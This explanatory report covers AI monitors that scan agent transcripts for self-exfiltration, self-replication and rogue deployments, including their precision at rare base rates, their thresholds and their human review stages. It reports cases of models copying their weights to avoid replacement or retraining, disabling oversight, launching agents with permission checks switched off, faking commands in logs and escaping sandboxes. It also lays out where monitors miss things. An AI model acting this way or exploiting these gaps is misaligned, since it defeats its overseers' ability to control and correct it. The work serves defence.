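# AI monitors that review agent transcripts for self-replication and exfiltration

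## Why anyone would have an AI read another AI's transcripts

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, files and a web browser. An agent asked to fix a bug might open the code, run a test, read the error, edit a file and run the test again, and continue this way for hours. The software around the model keeps a transcript of the run, which research papers often call a "trajectory". It records, in order, the instructions the agent received, each tool call and its result. For many current models, the transcript also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

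AI companies and outside testers now pass these transcripts to a second AI model, the monitor, which scores how likely each one is to contain behaviour the developer forbids. Some of that behaviour would put an agent beyond its developer's control, such as copying itself, moving its own weights or other protected data out of the company, or setting itself up to run where nobody supervises it. It is still unclear how reliably monitors catch this, though there is now a fair amount of evidence.

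### Copying, leaving and running unsupervised

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Self-exfiltration means that an AI system copies its own weights out of the systems its developer controls, without permission. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes how this could happen. The model would copy weights to an outside server, set up the software that lets it act as an agent there, and then buy or steal more computing power to keep going. Anthropic notes that the copying would do harm even if the rest of the plan failed, because the weights might be easier to steal from the outside server than from the company's own machines.

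Self-replication, in the broad sense, means setting up a new working copy of an agent or of its program. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) defines it more strictly, as an agent deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the environment the code runs in. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the same definition, but not every experiment meets it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to hack into another machine and install a working copy there. The website Live in the Future points out that the closed commercial models in that test installed the weights of Qwen, a model anyone can download, instead of their own. Those runs copied the agent program with a different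 model inside, which is self-replication in the broad sense but involves no self-exfiltration.

A rogue deployment need not involve copying weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the term in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An earlier online essay, *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, introduced the term to sort possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment can stay entirely inside the company, where monitoring only for outgoing data would miss it. Anthropic describes a version in which the model launches an instance of itself with reduced safeguards on the company's own systems, using either the company's chips or privileged access to its model service.

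Ordinary data theft is different because it doesn't leave an AI system running anywhere new. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, treats data exfiltration as a separate category. In simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions, Astra had a data-exfiltration rate of 4.3%, against 14.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These incidents were mostly things a careless employee might do, and the rates are little evidence of whether either model would try to copy itself. Data theft and self-exfiltration are harder to tell apart in a transcript, since uploading a customer database and uploading a file of model weights can take much the same command.

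An agent that strays beyond its task is not necessarily rogue. OpenAI attributes most of the misaligned behaviour it sees in coding work to overeagerness and to interpreting the user's permissions broadly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that in fewer than 0.01% of completions, the company's monitoring found the model working around restrictions to finish some version of what the user had asked for.

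Some cases are ambiguous. Even more rarely, in under 0.001% of completions, the same model wrote scripts to launch further agents with their permission checks switched off. In the example Anthropic gives, the agent was trying to debug a calendar tool, but starting another agent with less supervision also looks like the first step of a rogue deployment. A monitor that flags every such case will swamp its human reviewers with false alarms, but ignoring them all could mean missing a real rogue deployment.

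### From o1 to current models

In 2024, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's o1 for this kind of behavior. In one scenario, o1 found memos, supposedly from its developers, that described it as misaligned and due for replacement by a new model. In 2% of cases, it tried to exfiltrate what the scenario presented as its weights and overwrite the new model, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*. In a separate scenario, where o1 faced shutdown and saw signs that someone was monitoring it, it tried to deactivate the oversight mechanism 5% of the time. That rate fell below 1% when the testers gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly.

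The 2% is easy to overinterpret because the scenario was contrived. Apollo also thought catastrophic outcomes were unlikely, since o1 was not capable enough to carry out such a plan. It still recommended monitoring chains of thought for scheming, partly so that a monitoring system would be ready when more capable models arrived.

Claude Opus 4 produced a similar result in 2025. Tomorrow's World Today's *AI Models are Showing Signs of Defying Shutdown Commands* describes tests in which the model copied its supposed weights to outside servers in a scenario where it faced retraining for military use. Anthropic replied that the behaviour appeared only in exceptional circumstances and that its security measures would have stopped a real attempt.

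Both tests gave the model a dramatic reason to leave. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* instead put 21 agents into realistic production environments with no instruction to replicate, and found that the risk was widespread but depended heavily on context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes environments of this kind. In one, the agent has to keep a service running smoothly as demand changes; in another, an automated process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources. Starting another copy may simply be good engineering in these settings, so the results are hard to read as evidence of any drive to survive. They are more useful as a warning that replication can come out of routine work, with nothing in the chain of thought that looks like plotting.

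Models' measured ability to replicate has risen quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models were stronger at the early stages of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves and staying installed. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts in Palisade's test, compared with none for GPT-5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4. Live in the Future reports 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, which did copy its own weights, matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single graphics processor. Palisade also showed a chain of three hops, in which each new copy hacked the next machine and installed another copy there.

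Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, was not especially alarmed. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he objects that the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities, and that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network with every new break-in would be hard to overlook. These are fair reasons not to read the success rates as forecasts. But the second objection assumes that somebody is watching the network, and it is weaker for small models or for an agent that doesn't need to move any weights.

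METR has made the broadest outside assessment of the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the companies monitored those models. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected the robustness they could achieve to grow substantially within months. The assessment may be somewhat too favorable, because the companies could redact information about themselves and any of them could have left the exercise without the public knowing.

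Reports on newer models raise less concern about intent. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its monitoring of Fable 5.1 had found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategy to evade oversight. Even so, the company had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A clean monitoring record is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have caught such behaviour.

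### More text than people can read

People read some of the transcripts, but there are too many for them to read them all. Anthropic's experts read hundreds for its September assessment, which generated tens of thousands, not counting everyday use of the model inside the company. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks to forecast how Astra would behave as a coding agent among its own staff.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need 23,500 hours, or nearly twelve working years, to read them all. Anthropic used an AI-driven search instead. The search missed a set of transcripts, and staff found one more incident when they later scanned those.

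Ten minutes is also far too little for the longest runs. AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5 on simulated network attacks at 100 million tokens per attempt, according to Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, a blog post that draws on Anthropic's published results. A token is a word or part of one, and as a rule of thumb 100 million tokens make about 75 million English words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about two and a half working years to read one attempt. The true time may be much shorter, because token counts can include text that the model reads more than once, but even a tenth as much text would take about three months to read.

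So a model reads the transcripts first, and people review what it flags. But a model capable enough to follow everything a frontier agent does might share that agent's faults. Researchers in AI control, the field that plans for models that may be working against their developers, propose having a weaker, more trusted model watch the stronger one. Anthropic does something similar in training, where the older Claude Opus 4.8 reads Mythos 5.1's transcripts for signs of cheating.

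### Noticing and blocking

Monitoring detects and reports behaviour, while containment blocks it with technical barriers, such as sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and network rules, that work even when no one is watching.

A small incident in October 2026 shows what sandboxing and transcript review each contribute. During a security test by the Canadian AI company Cohere, a Qwen model tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing, and the sandbox stopped it, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*. The sandbox did this without anyone reading the transcript, but only the transcript showed that the model's written reasoning had ruled out using external tools just before it used one. Even with the transcript, the cause remained in dispute. Outside researchers thought the model had probably picked up a habit of saving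 files to Alibaba's servers during training, which would make this a stray upload rather than an escape attempt.

Containment can fail too. In July 2026, models under test broke out of their sandbox and into the AI platform Hugging Face. *AI Models Were Asked To Solve The Test* (The National Law Review, 2026) summarises the episode.

Somewhat surprisingly, Anthropic rates its internal monitoring as a "moderate" mitigating factor against self-exfiltration by Opus 4.6, and the extra security around the weights as only a "weak" one. It argues that such a complicated plan would almost certainly show in the model's reasoning, and that the model would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. It rates monitoring as weak against a rogue deployment inside the company, because a single successful launch could have serious consequences. The argument about self-exfiltration depends heavily on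 readable reasoning, so it may be less convincing for later models. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 had more control over what it writes in its reasoning than most earlier models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Offline review, which takes place after the run, gives the monitor the complete transcript and doesn't slow the agent down, but it comes too late to stop anything the agent did. The incident that Anthropic's first search missed happened in January 2026, and the company identified it in August.

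Review during the run can still change the outcome. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work inside the company with a system that pages humans who can halt a job. OpenAI's coding product Codex also has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox and blocks those it judges unsafe. Auto-review is therefore partly containment as well as monitoring, but its protection is only as good as the second model's judgement. The drawback of acting early is that the reviewer has to decide before the run's outcome is known. Anthropic combines live and offline review. In several of the Fable 5.1 episodes, a live check called auto mode stopped the command, and the offline review then showed how rare such commands were across all the traffic it covered.

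Autonomy evaluations, which test what an agent can or will do without supervision, need both containment and monitoring. They need containment because they encourage dangerous behaviour, sometimes with the usual safeguards turned off so that testers can see the model's full ability. They need monitoring because a score shows little about what a model is inclined to do, so testers have to read the transcript to find out what the agent tried to do and why. AISI cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench, its set of replication tests, would not mean that a model would try to replicate unprompted.

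Testers also discover gaps in containment by reading transcripts. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had retrieved files from outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The partner searched further and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had already done the same on the same evaluation.

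## How a monitor turns a transcript into an alert

A monitor can flag a step only if the software that keeps the transcript records it. In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company and found that the system missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that an agent gives parts of its work to (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

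An estimated 10% of the agents' activity during July's break-in at Hugging Face was missing from the transcripts, because sandboxes had reset or runs had ended early. Agents had also faked commands or their outputs in about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed after the break-in. A log that the agent cannot edit, such as the one a network or storage service keeps, is therefore a useful check on the transcript, especially for uploads.

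### What the monitor gets to read

Strong models are expensive to run, so companies often use a cheap monitor for most activity and save a better one for riskier work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a version of this for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily in-house. Both monitors ran on the older Claude Opus 4.6 but read different amounts of text. The narrower monitor read only the agent's latest output, including its chain of thought, and covered all such output from the most common agent tools. The broader one also read the prompt, which for an agent normally contains the conversation up to that point. It reviewed a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the agent acted through those tools, plus everything the narrower monitor flagged.

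Most runs contain many actions, so a 25% sample will probably include at least one of them. If Anthropic draws each action independently, the chance that none is sampled is about 6% for a run with ten actions and 42% for a run with three. When a late action is sampled, the monitor also receives the earlier steps. Sampling therefore works better for long runs than for a quick upload that takes two or three commands.

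Both monitors could read the agent's reasoning, which helps most when the command is ordinary. Charnock and colleagues cite METR results in which access to reasoning raised the average catch rate. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found only modest gains, perhaps because its agents were carrying out openly harmful requests and their actions already showed the harm. Because later models may reveal less in their reasoning, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read only the agent's actions.

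### Splitting a long run

The simplest design gives the monitor the whole transcript and asks for one verdict. The monitor can then connect a password the agent read at step 5 with an upload at step 300. But the transcript has to fit within what the model can read at once, and monitors tend to do worse on very long transcripts even when they fit. The verdict also arrives after the run has ended, unless the developer repeats the review during the run.

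Scoring each step gives earlier warning. In the experiments by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a monitor reads the transcript up to and including the latest step and gives that step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The series of scores shows a reviewer where the trouble started. But because the monitor rereads everything at each step, it reads about 100 times as much text for a run of 200 equally long steps as it would in a single pass. Reusing stored computation can reduce the extra compute this requires.

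Step scoring also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps. If the errors were independent, about 63% of harmless 100-step runs would contain at least one flag. Errors within a run tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower, but a threshold that gives a low false-alarm rate per step can still give far too high a rate per run.

A monitor can also read the transcript in chunks, in order, updating a running summary after each chunk and carrying it into the next. This keeps the amount of reading roughly proportional to the length of the run, and the monitor never has to hold the full transcript at once. The main weakness is that the summary can omit details that matter later. If the notes on chunk one leave out that the agent read a storage password, an upload in chunk nine may look routine. For self-replication, it makes sense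 to have the monitor keep explicit lists of the credentials the agent has read, the outside addresses it has contacted and the processes it has left running.

Anthropic also uses a related method called hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. When this method is applied to the chunks of one run, several copies of the model can work at once, which is faster than reading the chunks in order, but each copy summarises its chunk without seeing the earlier ones. Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarisation improved their monitors, though the results were still unreliable.

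### Instructions, score and threshold

A prompted monitor is a general-purpose model with written instructions. These usually define the forbidden behaviour, list exceptions and explain the scoring scale. A monitor for self-exfiltration might be instructed to rate how likely it is that the agent is moving model weights to a place its developer does not control, and to treat scheduled backups to approved storage as acceptable.

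Small differences in how a monitor's question is worded can affect its accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried several questions with their detectors. On one set of office-style tasks, asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested was enough. On another set, with long runs, questions that general produced false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A company looking for unknown problems can't do this because it can't name the side task in advance.

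Some monitors score a transcript immediately, and others write out their reasoning first. Immediate scoring is cheaper to run but can miss things. Anthropic found that its immediate-scoring monitor sometimes failed to flag transcripts in which an agent considered a misaligned action in its chain of thought and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted to know about these cases even though the agent had not taken the action. It later changed the broader of its two monitors to reason before scoring.

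The monitor flags a transcript when its score exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer can score a large set of harmless transcripts and pick the value that only a chosen share of them exceed, say 1%. A lower threshold catches more real attempts but also produces more false alarms. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Flagging 1% of them would produce 500,000 to a million flags a week. Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week.

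### Prompted models, classifiers and probes

A first filter can be a simple text scan instead of an AI model. After finding the incident that its first search of cybersecurity evaluations had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. This kind of scan works when the behaviour leaves a recognisable string of text, but it is much less useful against an agent that copies weights between two machines inside the company.

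Trained classifiers are more flexible. They learn from labelled examples and then return a score quickly and inexpensively. Anthropic notes that a classifier that reduces each interaction to one number can miss activity that is harmful only in aggregate, and that classifiers typically look for a fixed set of harms, so they may miss unexpected ones. Prompted models handle unexpected harms better. Developers can also change what these models look for by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt, and a reviewer can read the explanation that comes with the score. However, prompted models cost more to run and occasionally refuse requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 and other commercial models out of one comparison because those models blocked too many of the requests.

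A probe is a small classifier that takes as input an agent's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model made a statement that it had reason to know was false. To check an agent while it works, they insert a question after each tool call, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for. They then supply the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and compare the probe's outputs. A large gap suggests that "no" would be a lie.

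The best of these probes slightly outperformed text monitors that cost orders of magnitude more to run. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how probes compare with monitors that can. Outside testers can't run a probe without access to the model's internals. A probe trained on lies may also detect little when the agent treats copying the weights as a normal part of its task and would freely say so.

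### From a flag to a person

Nobody can read 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, so most flags go through further automatic filtering. Anthropic described an early version of this process in February 2026. A Claude Opus 4.5 monitor produced around 10,000 flags a week, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifier removed common false positives, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The number of flags later grew roughly tenfold, while the number of transcripts people read grew to about 50 a week.

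A second filter can discard incidents that the first one caught. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. In a small test, Anthropic inserted five staged transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage passed on four of them.

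*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that companies should report what share of staged attempts reaches human review, because the flag rate alone is a poor measure of the whole pipeline. If a monitor flags 90% of attempts and the next filter keeps 80% of those, only 72% reach a person. GovAI also wants companies to report how many of those the reviewers escalate, because a person can dismiss a real attempt. Anthropic's five transcripts give only limited information about the share of attempts that reaches review.

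The reviewer has to decide whether the agent had permission, whether it caused harm, and whether anything is still running. At Anthropic, worrying cases go to an internal Slack channel, where staff decide how thoroughly to investigate. They may reverse what the agent did, search for similar cases, and change the security rules or the monitor. The company has not measured how well these investigations catch a misaligned model.

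Constant harmless alerts can wear down the people checking them. Anthropic found that employees who had to approve an agent's commands were easily satisfied by commands that looked relevant to the task, probably because almost none of the commands they saw were malicious. Specialist reviewers may do better, but there is little public evidence either way. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test that measures how often the human reviewers behind the monitors notice flaws planted in agents' work.

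The speed of review varies widely. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Anthropic says its manual reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, or within a few days early in a model's deployment. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000 flags. A company would presumably bring in more reviewers in an emergency, but they would need to know what to look for.

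### The signs of replication

AISI's RepliBench tests break replication into four abilities: getting the weights, getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model AISI tried when it published the tests in 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could already rent cloud machines and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

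Those scores are now mostly outdated, since the newer models in Palisade's 2026 tests could install working copies on machines they had hacked. Persistence still seems to be the hardest part outside a test. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that running an escaped copy self-sufficiently and undetected was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits.

Each stage leaves visible traces, and ordinary engineering leaves much the same ones.

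| Stage | Signs in the transcript | Harmless look-alikes | What helps tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Listing folders of saved models, reading storage credentials, packing or uploading very large files | Backups, moving a model between clusters, loading a model for a test | Whether the task calls for the weights, and who controls the destination |
| Getting computing power | Renting machines, opening accounts, adding payment details, searching for idle graphics processors | Adding machines for an approved experiment | Whose account and budget the agent uses |
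| Installing a copy | Setting up model-serving software on a new machine, copying the agent program, sending the new model a test question | Launching a product, starting subagents for a large task | Whether the new agent has the usual permission checks and monitoring |
| Persisting | Scheduling restarts, adding login keys, placing spare copies on other machines | Keeping a website online, saving progress before a reboot | Whether the process outlives the task, and whether its owner knows how to stop it |

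A monitor shouldn't wait for all four rows to match before raising an alert. A rogue deployment inside the company can skip the first row because the weights are already there. Anthropic thinks an agent might conceivably start such a deployment just to get around a permission or a rate limit. The closed models in Palisade's tests installed a public model instead of themselves, so their transcripts would show a download when a monitor might be looking for an upload.

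The order of events carries information that single commands don't. Renting a machine and installing model-serving software are each unremarkable, but an agent that does one and then the other while fixing a typo on a web page is worth reviewing, even if every command succeeded and broke no explicit rule.

### An upload that might be a backup

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a training script that crashes when it restarts. The agent lists a folder of checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that training saves at intervals. This is reasonable because the script has to load a checkpoint, so a step-by-step monitor might give it a suspicion score of 5 out of 100. Next the agent opens another team's configuration file and reads a storage credential. The script may need data from that storage, but the file has no obvious connection to the crash, so the score rises to 40. Then the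 agent starts uploading the newest checkpoint to an address that appears nowhere in the task. The score rises to 95, above the threshold of 80, and triggers an alert.

Suppose another engineer tells an agent to copy the newest checkpoint to the company's backup storage every night. This agent lists the same folder, reads a credential and starts an upload. The commands differ mainly in the name of the credential and the destination.

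A monitor that sees only the agent's latest output could easily give both uploads the same score. The full transcript would show that one engineer asked for an upload and the other didn't. It could also show that the backup agent used a credential issued for backups, while the script-fixing agent borrowed one from another team, and the chain of thought might explain why.

The transcript may still not show who owns the destination. A storage address can include the company's name but belong to somebody else, so the monitor or the human reviewer needs a list of approved destinations from outside the transcript. An approval record would also help. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, so a reviewer there could check whether anyone had approved this one. The reviewer would also want to know which model's weights are in the folder. If they belong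 to a small research model, the upload is a leak of protected data but not self-exfiltration.

A harder case is an agent that uploads the checkpoint because the disk is full. It reasons openly about the lack of space, picks a free storage service and tells the engineer what it has done. Nothing in the transcript looks like scheming, so a monitor instructed to look for hidden goals might not flag it, even though the weights have left the company. Anthropic thinks an extreme workaround of roughly this kind is the most likely cause of a self-exfiltration attempt by Mythos Preview. Monitors should therefore be instructed to check where the weights went, whatever the agent's apparent reason.

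Whether an alert comes in time to stop an upload depends partly on the size of the file. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which gives reviewers more time. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes almost four and a half hours to upload. If Anthropic responded as fast as OpenAI did in the chatbot incident, it would stop the transfer in less than three hours, but well over half the file would already have been uploaded. A reviewer who opened the transcript a few days later would be too late to stop any of it.

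## What a detection rate means when attempts are rare

Suppose a company runs a monitor over one million transcripts, ten of which contain a real attempt at self-exfiltration. The monitor's detection rate is 80%, so it flags eight of the ten. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless transcripts it flags, is 1%, which means about 10,000 false alarms among the other 999,990 transcripts. A flagged transcript chosen at random therefore has roughly a 1 in 1,250 chance of containing a real attempt.

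This chance is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that really contain the behaviour. It depends on the detection rate *t*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all transcripts that contain an attempt. The monitor correctly flags a share *b* × *t* of all transcripts and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *f*, so:

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

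In the example, this is about 0.08%. When attempts are very rare, precision is roughly *b* × *t*/*f*, so reducing false positives improves it far more than catching the attempts the monitor still misses. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would improve precision by only a quarter, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would improve it almost tenfold.

The figure of ten attempts is invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. Tests don't reveal it, because researchers put many attacks in their test sets. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) checked eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

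*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of failed agent runs on data in which 87% of runs had failed. The detector's precision was about 97% to 99%. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught 63% of failures. With those rates, precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed, and 6% if one in a hundred did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, accounts for this by reporting precision at a stated base rate.

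One monitor can therefore be much more useful than another with a similar detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a public monitor prompt that asks a model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Running on Llama 3.3, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 4% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, about 10% of the runs flagged with Llama would be real hijackings, compared with 32% with Claude. At ten attempts per million runs, even the Claude version would raise more than 4,000 false alarms for each attempt it caught.

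### Adding a second filter

Now suppose the company passes every flag to a second filter, which keeps 90% of the real attempts and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real attempts left | Harmless transcripts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 8 | About 10,000 | 0.08% |
| After the second filter | 7.2 | About 100 | 6.7% |

A person could read 107 transcripts, and about one in fifteen would contain a real attempt. But the second filter also discards 0.8 real attempts on average.

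The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the only harmless transcripts that reach the second filter are those that looked suspicious enough for the monitor to flag. If the filter keeps 10% of them, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision falls to 0.7%. Developers should therefore test the second filter on the monitor's false alarms.

Abbasi and colleagues found that one of their simpler detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. If 2% of runs were attacks, the detector's precision would be 12% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if all were hard negatives. A monitor for self-exfiltration would presumably have lower precision on a team that often moves model checkpoints than on one that edits web pages, even if attempts were equally common on both.

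### From an attempt to someone who recognises it

An attempt can also escape notice because the monitor never receives the transcript, or because a person reads it and sees nothing wrong. The chance that the whole system catches an attempt is a product:

end-to-end detection = coverage × share flagged × share surviving later filters × share a human recognises

Coverage is the share of attempts whose transcripts reach the monitor. If coverage is 90%, the monitor flags 80% of the attempts it sees, 90% of those flags survive, and 90% of the surviving flags are recognised, then the company detects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%, of attempts. It would miss more than four in ten, even though every stage has a success rate of at least 80%.

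The human share is the least certain of the four. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave auditors up to 90 minutes per research project, AI assistance and the ability to run experiments. At one threshold, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. If 51% replaced the 90% in the example, end-to-end detection would fall to about 0.33.

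Sabotaged research is probably harder to recognise than an upload of model weights, where a reviewer can check the destination. But the study is still a good reason not to assume human reviewers are nearly perfect. They also raise false alarms. Reviewers with these rates would escalate about four real attempts and 31 harmless transcripts from the 107 left after the second filter.

Multiplying the four shares is only correct if each one is a share of the attempts that made it through the previous stage. An attempt that is obvious to the monitor is probably obvious to a person too, so multiplying averages from separate tests could make the system look worse than it is. Coverage figures can make it look better than it is. A company might monitor 90% of its agents' ordinary work but a much smaller share of rogue deployments, because when an agent starts an unsupervised copy, the monitor may have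 no access to that copy's activity.

The alternative is to test the whole oversight process at once. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout a company's agent activity, including the parts that monitors don't cover, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They compare this to the US Transportation Security Administration's practice of projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. Such tests probably overstate real detection, since reviewers who suspect a test behave differently. Their results also depend on how realistic the planted material is. GovAI likewise says that staged attempts are informative only if they resemble what a misaligned agent would do.

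The system is more likely to catch an agent that makes repeated attempts. If it had an independent 58% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of three about 93% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because an agent that repeats a method will probably meet the same blind spot each time. Similarly, two monitors that share a blind spot don't give independent chances of detection.

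### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Many papers summarise a monitor's performance with a single number, the AUROC. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold.

AUROC is the average detection rate across all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so it gives equal weight to thresholds nobody would use. The range below 1% contributes only a hundredth of the average. A monitor might give nightly backups its highest scores, real attempts the next highest, and everything else low scores. If backups make up 1% of harmless transcripts, its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no attempts until its threshold is low enough to flag every backup.

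In a similar case, Gao (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would carry out harmful instructions planted in a tool's output (*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. The two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single runs, while each case groups up to ten runs of the same task. Still, a developer who saw only the AUROC would not have known that the probe missed every case at that threshold.

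The two measures can move in opposite directions. In an exploratory test on a different task, predicting when a model would refuse a request, Gao changed a probe's training to concentrate on low false-positive rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. A similar change aimed at 5% made detection worse, so this approach does not reliably improve detection.

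*PSA*, an online post on reporting classifier results, recommends that researchers give detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. These are much more useful than AUROC alone, but when attempts are very rare, even a 0.1% false-positive rate is high because it would produce 1,000 false alarms per million transcripts.

Measuring detection at still lower rates takes a great many harmless transcripts, so it is tempting to extrapolate. One simple model assumes that the detection rate and the false-positive rate fall on a straight line when both are converted to log-odds. The odds of an 80% chance are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The model is:

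log-odds(*t*) = *a* + *c* × log-odds(*f*)

Here *a* sets the height of the line and *c* its slope. With a slope of 1, the monitor that catches 80% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 28% at 0.1% and only 4% at 0.01%. With a slope of 0.5, it would catch 56% and 28% at those rates. The slope greatly affects the detection rate, and a developer needs at least two measured points to estimate it.

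The two filters in the earlier example had a combined false-positive rate of 0.01% and still caught 72% of attempts. Raising the first monitor's threshold until its own false-positive rate fell to 0.01% would catch far fewer attempts under either slope. The second filter has this advantage only if it detects something the first monitor didn't, such as who owns the destination of an upload.

Extrapolating along a straight line fails badly for the monitor that ranks backups above real attempts, because its detection rate drops to zero just below the range where it looked excellent. It can also fail if some attempts are indistinguishable from routine work while others are obvious. Gao does not extrapolate and sets thresholds only where there are enough harmless cases to support them.

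### Why a hundred harmless transcripts are too few

To set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, a developer might score 100 harmless transcripts and use the highest score as the threshold. On average, this gives a rate of about 1%. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of research on detecting computer intrusions, calculates the expected number of false alarms by dividing the number of new harmless items by one more than the number used to set the threshold. For a million new harmless transcripts and a sample of 100, that is about 9,900 false alarms, however good the monitor is.

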